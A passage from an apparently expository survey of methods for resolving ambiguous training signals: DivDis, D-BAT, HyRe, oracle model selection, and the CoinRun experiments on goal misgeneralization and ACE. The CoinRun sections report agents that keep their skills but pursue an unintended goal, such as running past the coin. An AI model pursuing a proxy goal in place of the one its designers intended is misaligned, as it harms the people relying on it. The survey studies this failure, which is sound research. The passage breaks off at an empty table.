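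Results are also mixed on the original datasets, where some exceptions remain in training. Many methods for this setting need *group labels*, which record both the bird and the background for at least some images. On the celebrity photographs, the method JTT reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy when the experimenters used group labels to tune it, and DivDis reached 55.0%. Without the labels, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. The comparison without labels may matter more in practice, since *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that group labels are rarely available.

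These results are now partly out of date. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried Waterbirds as a test of misleading correlations but dropped it because three newer image models, DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the link between bird and background at all. That finding applies to the original dataset, not the fully correlated one, but a 46-point gap between two methods on networks from 2022 is still a poor guide to the gap on current networks.

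### Collapsed lungs again

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the public chest X-rays that contain the chest-drain shortcut. They trained two heads, hoping that one would detect the drain and the other the collapsed lung. For patients with collapsed lungs but no drain, DivDis raised the AUC to 0.737, from 0.717 with ordinary training. For patients with a drain, the AUC hardly changed (0.904 to 0.902). A gap of 0.165 between the two groups remained, so the chosen head was still far from relying on the lung alone.

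The set-up also relies on extra information. Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. To do that, someone had to know which X-rays showed drains, and therefore had to suspect already that a classifier might rely on them. A hospital without that suspicion would have to use X-rays in whatever proportions they arrived.

DivDis gave a larger improvement on images of lymph-node tissue. The task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital absent from the source data, which contain 455,954 labelled images. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. The source of the ambiguity is less clear here, because nobody deliberately added a second concept. DivDis also has 16 target labels by default to choose with, whereas the other methods had none.

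### How many labels the choice takes

The appendix to the paper gives a number of labels that is always enough. With N heads, the best one wins with probability at least 1 − δ after

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the second best. The proof is short. The best head is sure to win if every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least one of the N measurements misses by more than that is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

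For two heads and a 5% chance of failure, m is 36 if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points and 877 if they differ by 10. The number of heads matters much less, since going from 2 to 20 with a difference of 50 points raises m only from 36 to 54. In practice, more heads will often mean a smaller Δ, which increases m, although mistakenly choosing the second-best head then does less damage.

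The formula can overestimate the number of labels needed. If one of two heads is perfect, the other is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the labels contain no mistakes, 29 random labels are enough, but the formula gives 877.

The proof also covers only labels on randomly chosen inputs, whereas DivDis by default labels the inputs with the highest disagreement scores. Those inputs may not be representative, even of the inputs on which the heads disagree. For example, the 16 photographs with the highest scores could all show the same stretch of desert, and DivDis would then select a head that did well there even if it did badly on beaches and dirt tracks. The one-label result on digits and vehicles suggests that this was not a problem on that dataset, but the proof doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

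### What the labeller has to get right

Lee and colleagues call the second-stage labels "ground truth". This was accurate in their experiments, because the labels came from the same datasets as the test answers. Outside a benchmark, calling labels ground truth requires two assumptions.

One assumption behind DivDis is that someone can label rare cases correctly. The disagreement score selects inputs that break the usual pattern, and people may have little practice with those. A cow in a desert is easy to recognise, but a collapsed lung without a drain may be small and easy to miss. If radiologists tend to miss the same cases as the classifier that relies on the drain, their labels will favour that classifier, and asking them for more labels will not fix this.

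The other assumption is that the labels follow the intended concept. Suppose a hospital saves its radiologists' time by taking the 16 labels from treatment records, which count a patient as having a collapsed lung if someone inserted a drain. Every untreated collapse among the 16 then gets the label "no collapse". The drain classifier scores 16 out of 16, which looks like strong evidence that it learned the intended concept. The training labels may have come from the same records, in which case the new labels have the same ambiguity.

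The detection step requires unlabelled data that contain exceptions to the pattern in the training data. If the new photographs also show every cow on grass, the animal and background heads agree on every photograph and their mutual information is at its maximum. Training will then push the heads towards some other difference.

### Later work on choosing among heads

Yoonho Lee, the first author, returned to the identification step with a method called HyRe in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). The paper applies HyRe mainly to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. People want different things from a chatbot, so there may be no single intended concept, and the right reading of the same training data can vary by user.

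HyRe uses 100 heads and no disagreement term. Each head has a fixed random function added to its output, which makes the heads extrapolate differently even though all of them fit the training data. When a few labelled examples arrive from a user, head k receives the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σⱼ exp(−L_j),

where L_k is the number of those examples that it gets wrong. Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37 relative to the others. In terms of Bayes' rule, this amounts to treating the labeller as wrong about 27% of the time. DivDis keeps only the winning head, whereas HyRe lets several heads share the decision, so one bad label does less harm. When Lee, Williams and colleagues replaced the count of mistakes with cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, a single bad label could all but eliminate a head. On one test set, accuracy after ten labels was then 62% instead of 71%.

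One experiment is close to the two-world argument. It reweighted the same 100 heads using examples either from people who rated answers for helpfulness or from people who rated them for harmlessness. Helpfulness examples raised the ensemble's accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% to 68.4%, and harmlessness examples raised its accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%. The labels therefore moved the ensemble towards the concept they expressed, but not very far. A model trained specifically on harmlessness reached 73.3% on harmlessness, though its accuracy on helpfulness fell to 32.1%. The 100 heads apparently included no very good judge of harmlessness, and Lee, Williams and colleagues state that reweighting cannot recover a target outside the range of the ensemble. They give the same explanation for why reweighting brought no real gain on four other datasets, which cover online comments,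 product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

Lee, Williams and colleagues found that choosing which examples to label made little difference. On a benchmark for reward models, accuracy after 40 labels was 88.8% with random examples and between 89.0% and 89.8% with selected ones. After one label, random examples were ahead. So the large advantage of contested inputs on digits and vehicles does not hold in general. They also report that in early experiments, loss terms that force heads to differ, including the one in DivDis, often gave worse ensembles, because the heads became more diverse but less accurate. On the lymph-node images, however, HyRe reached 75.2%, well below the 90.4% reported for DivDis, although DivDis had also trained on unlabelled images from a new hospital.

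Other work changes one of the two steps and omits the other. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* removes the need for target data in the detection step. It finds that image generators, at certain points in training, produce combinations of features absent from their training images, and it trains classifiers to disagree on the generated images. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to differ on unlabelled data and uses their disagreements to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes. It doesn't have to choose a head because it needs only the disagreements.

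*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) trains a single classifier and provides the missing information during training, as pairs of images that should get the same prediction. With 124 pairs, it reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy on a fully correlated version of Waterbirds, where the best competing method reached 56.7%. The paper also tests the reverse task, in which the background is the intended concept and the bird is the distraction. A pair that shows one bird on two backgrounds is useful for the first task but would be wrong for the second, so whoever makes the pairs has to know which concept is intended.

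## D-BAT and tests that choose the classifier with the test labels

DivDis trains its heads at the same time and treats them equally. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) starts with an ordinary network and then trains a second one to disagree with it. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT at about the same time as DivDis. Disagreeing with the first network does not by itself make the second a corrected version of it.

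### Training a second network against the first

The first network, h₁, learns from the labelled source data in the usual way, so simplicity bias tends to lead it to the simplest feature. The second network, h₂, then minimises

(loss on the source labels) + α · (agreement with h₁ on the unlabelled inputs),

where α sets how much the second term counts. With two possible labels, the agreement on one input is

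A = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 0, and so on. The quantity in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ is 98% sure that the desert cow is a cow. If h₂ is also 98% sure, the penalty is 3.2. If h₂ gives "cow" only 3%, the penalty falls to 0.05.

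D-BAT scores each input separately, so it works on small batches, whereas DivDis measures a statistical relation between two heads over many inputs. D-BAT's candidates are also separate networks, with no shared body.

Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from domain adaptation theory. They assume that some classifier is as good as possible on both the source and the target data. The target error of h₁ is then at most its disagreement with the classifier that disagrees with it most while still fitting the source data. D-BAT trains h₂ to approximate that classifier, so h₂ represents the worst case for h₁. The derivation gives no reason to think h₂ is more likely to be right than h₁.

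The paper also proves that D-BAT finds a second feature in a simple case. Each input has a colour and a shape, both coded 0 or 1, and both always equal the label in the source data. The first network uses only colour. In the proof, the unlabelled data contain only inputs whose colour and shape have different codes.

| Colour | Shape | Data | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Source | 0 | 0 |
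| 1 | 1 | Source | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Unlabelled | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Unlabelled | 0 | 1 |

The source labels determine h₂'s answers in the first two rows, and the agreement penalty determines them in the last two. These answers match the shape column exactly. If h₁ had used shape, the same proof would show that h₂ is a colour classifier, so the theorem guarantees that h₂ uses a different feature from h₁, but not that it uses the intended one.

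Its conditions are also strict. Real images have more than two features, and a real collection of new photographs will include some cows on grass, where a correct h₂ must agree with h₁ and is penalised for it. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also fail if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, because h₂ can then learn to recognise which set an image belongs to and disagree on that basis, without using a new feature.

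### Who picked the network in the results

For their main results, Pagliardini and colleagues trained two D-BAT networks on each dataset and reported the accuracy of the one that scored higher on labelled validation images.

Those labels come from outside the source data. For the three artificial datasets, the misleading feature is set at random in the validation images, as it is in the test images. For Waterbirds and for Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the validation images come from the same distribution as the test images. For the lymph-node slides, they come from a hospital that appears in neither the training set nor the test set. On five of the six datasets, then, the classifier was chosen using labels from the target setting. This is slightly stricter than *oracle selection*, which chooses the best candidate using the test labels, but a hospital with no labelled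 target data could not use either method.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Better D-BAT network | Average of both D-BAT networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | not reported |
| Digit with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | not reported |
| Digit with vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | not reported |
| Waterbirds (original) | 86.0% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Lymph-node slides | 80.3% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

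Averaging the two networks' predictions avoids having to choose between them, and on the last three datasets it does about as well as picking the better one. The choice matters most on the first three, where the misleading feature predicts every source label. Pagliardini and colleagues omit the averages for those datasets because they already know that ordinary networks learn nothing useful on them. Calling what those networks learn useless assumes that the labels refer to shape. If the labellers had been sorting the digits by colour, the network scoring 12.3% would be the one to keep.

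On the three natural datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues also used the labels before that final choice, to set α by validation accuracy. Across all their experiments, α ranged from one millionth to 1. They warn that too large a value can force h₂ to make mistakes when h₁ already generalises well.

D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar images, which is useful even if nobody chooses a single network from it. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five categories of small photographs and then showed them images from other categories. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident, while the D-BAT ensembles were mostly below 70%. On familiar images, the D-BAT ensembles were almost as accurate as ordinary ones (91.2%, against 92%). If a colour classifier and a shape classifier contradict each other, their average is near 50%, which is a sensible output for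 a system that will pass the image to a person.

### Is the second network the right one?

One could avoid needing labels by always deploying h₂. Let q be the probability that h₁ learned the intended concept, and suppose that h₂ learned it whenever h₁ did not. If the two disagree on a share r of target inputs, the expected error is (1 − q)r for deploying h₁ and qr for deploying h₂, so h₂ is the better choice only if q is below one half. Since h₁ usually follows the simplest feature, always deploying h₂ amounts to assuming that the simplest concept is probably wrong.

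Pagliardini and colleagues reject that prior. They write that complex features are not better in themselves, and that the best classifier may be among the few simplest. They train the networks one after the other partly to keep the simplest classifier, because nobody knows in advance which features are misleading. When they trained both networks at once on a toy problem, they got two classifiers that were both more complicated than the simplest one.

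The rule would still do well on standard benchmarks. Benoit and colleagues report the accuracy of each of D-BAT's two networks for ten kinds of network on two datasets. The second network was more accurate in 17 of the 20 comparisons. With a ResNet-50 (a common image network) pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, worst-group accuracy on fully correlated Waterbirds was 30.1% for the first network and 67.7% for the second.

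This is weak support for the prior, because Waterbirds was designed so that the bird is the right answer and the easy background is the wrong one. A rule that rejects easy features will look good on datasets built to penalise them. DivDis did worse than ordinary training on celebrity photographs with wavy hair as the label, which suggests what can happen when the easier feature is the intended one. Rejecting the simplest of five candidates also leaves four to choose from.

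Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) discuss a similar case in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. The training photographs show six activities, each in a typical place, such as climbing on rock. In the test photographs the activities happen elsewhere, such as climbing on ice, and more complex classifiers happen to do better on them. Teney and colleagues stress that this is not a general benefit, since the same photographs and labels could equally well be used for a task of recognising places.

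### The right loss depends on the unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information, which DivDis uses, is the wrong way to measure how different two classifiers are. They use the DivDis toy problem, in which a vertical and a horizontal boundary both fit the source points, but take unlabelled points only from the two quarters without source points, where the two classifiers always disagree. If the first classifier has the horizontal boundary, maximising disagreement with it gives a second classifier with the vertical boundary, while minimising mutual information gives one with a diagonal boundary.

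Lee and colleagues had used unlabelled points from all four quarters, and DivDis found the vertical boundary. Benoit and colleagues explain the difference in their Proposition 1. They take the vertical boundary as the intended concept, fix the first classifier at the horizontal one, allow only straight boundaries through the centre, and assume every prediction is fully confident. They also use a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence, so that only the loss differs between the methods.

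| Disagreement rate of the two concepts in the unlabelled data | Second classifier with D-BAT | Second classifier with sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The intended concept | A diagonal boundary |
| 50% | The exact opposite of the first classifier | The intended concept |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the classifiers disagree on every unlabelled point. If the two concepts disagree on all of these points, a second classifier that learns the intended concept minimizes the penalty and also fits the source labels. If the concepts disagree on only half of them, the only boundary that disagrees with the first classifier on every point is that classifier's own boundary with the classes swapped. Swapping the classes gets the source labels wrong, but the penalty for confident agreement has no upper limit and outweighs the loss from those errors.

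In this problem, mutual information is zero when the classifiers disagree on half the points, so minimizing it suits concepts that disagree half the time. If the concepts always disagree, the boundary has to cut through the middle of each contested quarter. At a disagreement rate d between 50% and 100%, sequential DivDis misses the intended boundary by an angle of arctan(2 − 1/d), which is 34 degrees at d = 75% and 45 degrees at d = 100%.

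Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with real networks on the images that pair a digit with a vehicle. Each method was most accurate at its own disagreement rate and lost up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Adjusting α did not make up the loss. Below a rate of 50%, every method's accuracy fell towards chance as the unlabelled data grew more like the source data. This weakness matters because exceptions such as cows on sand are usually rare, so disagreement rates are usually low.

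On celebrity photographs the choice of loss mattered less.

| Disagreement rate (celebrity photographs) | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Sequential DivDis matched D-BAT even at D-BAT's best rate. Including some exceptions in the unlabelled data made a difference of 8 to 13 points, while the two losses differed by at most about 3 points.

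Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of how often the intended and misleading concepts disagree, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable disagreement rate. To collect photographs on which the two concepts disagree half the time, someone must already have a good idea of what both are.

### Candidates can differ and all be wrong

Even with ideal unlabelled data, making candidates differ doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. In Proposition 2, Benoit and colleagues take n target inputs with two possible labels and construct 2n − 1 candidates. Any two of these candidates agree on at most half of the inputs, but none is right on more than half.

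An example with four photographs shows how. Six candidates each label only two photographs correctly, a different pair for each candidate, and a seventh labels all four incorrectly. Any two of the seven agree on at most two photographs, so the set is as diverse as the proposition requires. Yet even someone who knew all four true labels could not choose a candidate that scores above 50%.

The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of binary strings designed to be far apart, and works when n is a power of two. The paper states the result for every n, which is slightly too strong because no such set of five candidates exists for n = 3. This doesn't affect the main point that requiring diversity alone allows a very large number of useless candidates.

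Training does not produce arbitrary labellings, so it might avoid such sets. To test this, Benoit and colleagues took the labels that a candidate gave to a set of images, trained two new networks on them from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on other images. Random labels gave 63% agreement and the true concept gave 83%. Candidates from D-BAT and DivDis gave 82% and 81%, so they followed consistent rules that networks can learn. But those candidates were right on only 60.1% and 57.3% of the test images, so the rules were mostly not the intended one.

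The starting point of training therefore matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of network design and pretraining.

| Dataset and method | Best combination | Second best |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, fully correlated, D-BAT | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Waterbirds, fully correlated, DivDis | 70.5% | 49.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 79.2% | 61.9% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 70.7% | 55.9% |

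The second-best choice scores 10 to 21 points lower than the best. No combination was best on both datasets. The best one on Office-Home, a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures, reached only 22.7% on Waterbirds with DivDis. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy scored well below the best one in every case, so ImageNet accuracy did not identify the best choice either. Finding the right combination takes an extensive search, which needs labels to compare the combinations.

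The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled photographs fixed and built two sets of unlabelled ones. With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a plain fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50. With the second, it reached 55.4% and 77.0% respectively. The two designs learn different shortcuts, and D-BAT succeeds when the unlabelled photographs contradict the shortcut its first network learned.

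Training more candidates did not close these gaps. With the second-best combination on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT network scored 57.1% whether there were two candidates or five. DivDis went from 49.4% with two heads to 48.4% with five. In a separate test with the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, increasing the number of heads to as many as 64 made DivDis worse.

However, this may be due more to the datasets than to any general advantage of using two candidates. Waterbirds has one well-known misleading feature, so two candidates could in principle be enough. On the collages with four predictive parts, DivDis did better with four heads than with two. On the same kind of collages, Teney and colleagues improved their best accuracy on the clothing part from 59.6% with 8 networks to 71.7% with 96.

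### What an oracle score measures

Benoit and colleagues state that they assume an oracle that picks the best candidate after training. The resulting score is the highest accuracy in the set, so it shows whether the detection step produced a good candidate, but not whether anyone could have recognised it.

No single classifier does well in both of the imaginary worlds from the earlier proof, but the pair has an oracle score of 100% in each. This is because the oracle picks the animal classifier in one world and the background classifier in the other, which is possible only by using the labels that distinguish the worlds.

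Oracle scores are still worth measuring. If the best of a hundred candidates is poor, no labels, questions or priors can pick out a good one, and researchers know they have to improve the detection step. One set of candidates can also serve people with different intentions, such as the hospital and the auditor in the chest-drain example. Teney and colleagues add that an oracle score indicates how well any selection method could do, including methods not yet invented.

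A low oracle score shows that no way of choosing from that set of classifiers would do well, but a high score is useful only if there is a way to choose without the test labels. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to select a model. They accept oracle results as an intermediate step, provided that researchers label them as such, limit their own access to the test data and don't compare them with results obtained without an oracle.

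That last condition matters because picking the best of several scores raises the result by itself. If 64 classifiers guess at random between two classes on 100 test images, the best will get about 62% right on average. With 10,000 images it will get about 51%, so the effect is small on large test sets, but the accuracies of real networks vary by more than chance. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for data that change over time, describes splitting the target data in two, choosing the model on one part and reporting its accuracy on the other. This removes the gain from lucky guesses, but the choice still uses target labels, which the paper regards as never valid in practice but informative about how an algorithm behaves. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several new settings at once, because one choice is less likely to fit them all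 by accident.

Confidence can't reliably replace the oracle in choosing a classifier, because one that relies on the background can be as confident about a cow in the desert as one that relies on the animal. Methods that select models without labels often use confidence or a similar measure, and *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) points out that they assume it correlates with accuracy. The paper's method instead chooses which inputs to label to separate the models quickly, much as DivDis does with its heads.

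### Choosing one network or averaging them all

The method of Teney and colleagues needs no unlabelled target data for training. They train up to 96 small classifiers on the same features and penalise each pair for having similar input gradients, which measure how a classifier's output changes when its input changes slightly. Two classifiers that respond to different parts of an image have dissimilar gradients. The method uses outside information only after training, to choose a classifier, and they suggest getting it from a small labelled set from the new setting, specially altered examples, or an expert who inspects what each classifier responds to.

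The experiments use an oracle to choose a classifier, but they also include the accuracy of a typical classifier and that of the whole collection combined, neither of which requires a choice. The second dataset below, PACS, tests whether networks trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches can recognise the same objects in paintings.

| 64 classifiers | Typical one | All combined | Best, by oracle |
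|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, ordinary training | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Activities, with the gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| Paintings, ordinary training | 84.5% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| Paintings, with the gradient penalty | 85.1% | 84.6% | 86.8% |

On the activities, users can get most of the benefit without an oracle, since the combined classifiers improve by 3 points. The best diversified classifier beats a typical ordinary one by 5.1 points, but 2.9 of those points come from using an oracle rather than from diversification. On the paintings, the combined collections score the same with and without the penalty, so a user who could not choose among the classifiers would gain almost nothing from it.

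To check that their best painting classifier was not just lucky, Teney and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to finding horses and people in another collection of photographs. Its AUC was 79.7%, against 74.6% for the best ordinary classifier. This is good evidence that the classifier had learned something more general, although it had still been picked with labels from paintings. Teney and colleagues also respond to the objection that other methods train only one model. They argue that those methods went through a hidden selection too, because researchers seldom publish a method that fails on the test set.

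Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, apply D-BAT's agreement penalty to ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images. They have no separate unlabelled set, so they train the models to disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble. They compare an oracle's choice of a single model with averaging all the models' predictions and with averaging their weights.

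Averaging worked best on artistic versions of ImageNet objects. A single ordinary model scored 44.7%, while averaging the predictions of five diversified models gave 48.7% and averaging fifty gave 53.8%. When an oracle picked one model from each ensemble, the diversified models only matched the best alternatives, which included ordinary models trained with varied settings. Under the same oracle, DivDis scored 40.8% and a version of D-BAT scored 44.3%, both below the single ordinary model.

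Averaging helps when models make different mistakes about the same concept, because the mistakes partly cancel. It can't resolve a disagreement between an animal classifier and a background classifier, where one is right and the other is wrong for a consistent reason. Rubinstein and colleagues' gains are therefore evidence that diversity makes an ensemble more accurate on ImageNet, but they are little help in choosing between classifiers under complete correlation.

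The same paper contains an extreme case of detection without a usable classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues looked for the ensemble whose disagreement best distinguished corrupted images from normal ones. An ensemble of five models detected corrupted images better than any of the alternatives they compared, but its models gave five different answers to practically every image, including normal ones, and it classified only 1% of normal images correctly.

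## CoinRun: one human choice, or a mixture of both goals

An oracle picks the best candidate by consulting the test labels. A 2023 experiment with the video game CoinRun instead had a person choose once between the two candidate goals. The experiment also tested training on the average of the two goals, which requires no choice.

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. The candidates are now reward functions, and a disagreement point is a game situation that two of them score differently.

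### A coin that was always on the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and collecting it ends the level. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

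Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021, published 2022). The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a failure of capability instead.

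In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn exactly the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this condition by defining training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same ways of acting are optimal for both in every training environment. The agent then tends to learn whichever objective is easier, which in CoinRun seems to be going right.

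A third candidate is "go to the wall", because the coin in training always stood next to a wall. To separate this from "go right", Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which fits "go right". But the system's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same training had produced two different wrong goals. Ordinary levels with a randomly placed coin would not separate these two, since the wall is always at the right-hand end. The number of candidates the detection step can find therefore depends on which new levels are available.

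In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, but the same behaviour is correct if it was meant to collect yellow things.

A few exceptions in the training levels can be enough to prevent the failure. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Both changes reward the agent in situations where the two goals differ, so the goals are no longer perfectly correlated.

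A single candidate's uncertainty is a poor way to find the inputs that matter, for agents as well as classifiers. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for the next action whenever it was unusually unsure of its own. This always worked better than acting without help, but the agent asked most often when it reached the far right wall, by which time it had usually passed the coin.

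*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue in new settings. A good prediction would show what the agent has learned, but someone would still have to say which goal its designers intended.

### Fifty levels and one answer

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, set out to solve this problem with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had, and saw the same failure. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

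The ACE agent also began with ordinary levels, where it gathered examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward. Each example consisted of the last two images, which show how the character is moving, and a grey bar that encodes the action. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly to the right and saved the first 50 time steps of each level, so it had at most 2,500 steps of new experience, all without rewards.

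To detect the divergence, ACE compared this experience with the training examples and produced two reward functions. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and R₁ to getting the coin. To identify the intended goal, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each reward function, and picked the one with the coin as showing success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using R₁ as its reward.

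Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that maximises the average of R₀ and R₁, so no human has to choose between them. For comparison, they ran a simple program that always moves right and jumps at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
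| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The first row is high because a character that runs right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent does only slightly better, probably because it avoids more monsters and lava. Armstrong and colleagues therefore measure gains over the first row, and describe the final ACE agent's gain as more than four times the standard agent's, although the coin rate rose by about a fifth.

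The standard agent and the final ACE agent each played 50,000 test levels, so chance differences between levels would account for only a few tenths of a percentage point. Why the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels is less clear, because the experiment did not include an agent trained with the real reward on randomly placed coins. Such an agent would have shown how many of those levels a good player could complete. The ACE agent also had extra practice on the new kind of level. This was very little compared with the 200 million time steps of the original training, but giving the standard agent the same amount with "go right" as its reward would have made the comparison cleaner.

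The ACE agent's behaviour is better evidence that its goal had changed. In the level where the standard agent was stuck at the wall, the ACE agent turned round and went back for the coin.

### Was there new reward information?

Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that ACE "uses no new reward information in the new environment". Later, they write that the person's choice gives the agent a "single bit of information" about which reward is correct. The first statement is true in a narrow sense, because the game gave no reward in the new levels. But a person's answer about which situation deserves a reward is also reward information.

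What is impressive about the experiment is how little it asked of the person. One easy question took the place of rewards for thousands of new situations, because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two. (Whether people could answer such questions about less obvious situations is another matter.)

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent will ultimately be able to make this choice itself, but they leave that for later papers. By the two-world argument, an agent can choose well on its own only if it has a prior over concepts. For example, it might assume that people who put a coin in a game usually want the player to collect it. That assumption is sensible for video games, but it comes from knowledge of people rather than from the 50 levels.

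Outsiders also couldn't check whether ACE already contained a prior of this kind, because the paper describes the algorithm as proprietary and doesn't explain how it arrives at its two reward functions. Daniels and colleagues published a loss function for ACE in 2025, which lets readers examine the method's assumptions, but the CoinRun paper has to be judged on its results, which cover one game, one change to the levels and two candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues hope that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization, but that would go far beyond these results.

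### Pursuing both goals

The prudent agent got the coin more often than the standard agent, even though no one told it which goal was right. This doesn't contradict the two-world argument, which was about classifiers that must give each input a single label. A game character can run to the right-hand end and then come back for the coin, and so succeed whichever goal the designers intended.

Under the original rules, collecting the coin ends the level, so a character that hedges has to run past the coin to the right-hand end and then return. This takes extra time and may be impossible after a long drop. The detour may partly explain the 6-point gap between the prudent agent and the final ACE agent. However, Armstrong and colleagues report only how often the prudent agent got the coin, not how often it reached the right-hand end, which would matter more to a designer who wanted the character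 to go right.

Averaging is only one way to combine goals. In a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP episode 18, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*), Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the rewards, because people tend to have diminishing returns. For example, people value both art and human lives, and few would give up all of one for more of the other, even if they can't state an exchange rate.

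Suppose one way of playing scores 1 on the first goal and 0.3 on the second, while another scores 0.6 on both.

| Scores on the two goals | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.65 | ln 1 + ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | ln 0.6 + ln 0.6 = −1.02 |

The first has the higher average, and the second has the higher sum of logarithms. With an average, a gain of 0.1 on one goal always makes up for a loss of 0.1 on the other. The sum of logarithms depends on proportional changes, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other, and going from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth as much as going from 0.6 to 0.8. Neglecting either goal therefore lowers the sum sharply.

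The two rules differ even more when the agent can't achieve both goals. Suppose it can reach either the coin or the end in each level, but not both, and that it goes for the coin with probability p. Its average success is p on the coin goal and 1 − p on the other. The plain average of these is one half for every p, so it gives the agent no reason to hedge. The sum of their logarithms, ln p + ln(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5.

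Suppose we assign a probability of 0.7 to the coin being the intended goal, and weight the goals accordingly. The weighted average is highest at p = 1, which means always going for the coin. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a post about the risks of optimising a stand-in for the real goal, makes the general point that maximising a weighted sum of rewards is equivalent to maximising the most likely one only if the rewards are mutually exclusive. The weighted sum of logarithms, 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.7.

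| Rule (mutually exclusive goals, 70% for the coin) | Success if the coin was meant | Success if the end was meant | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
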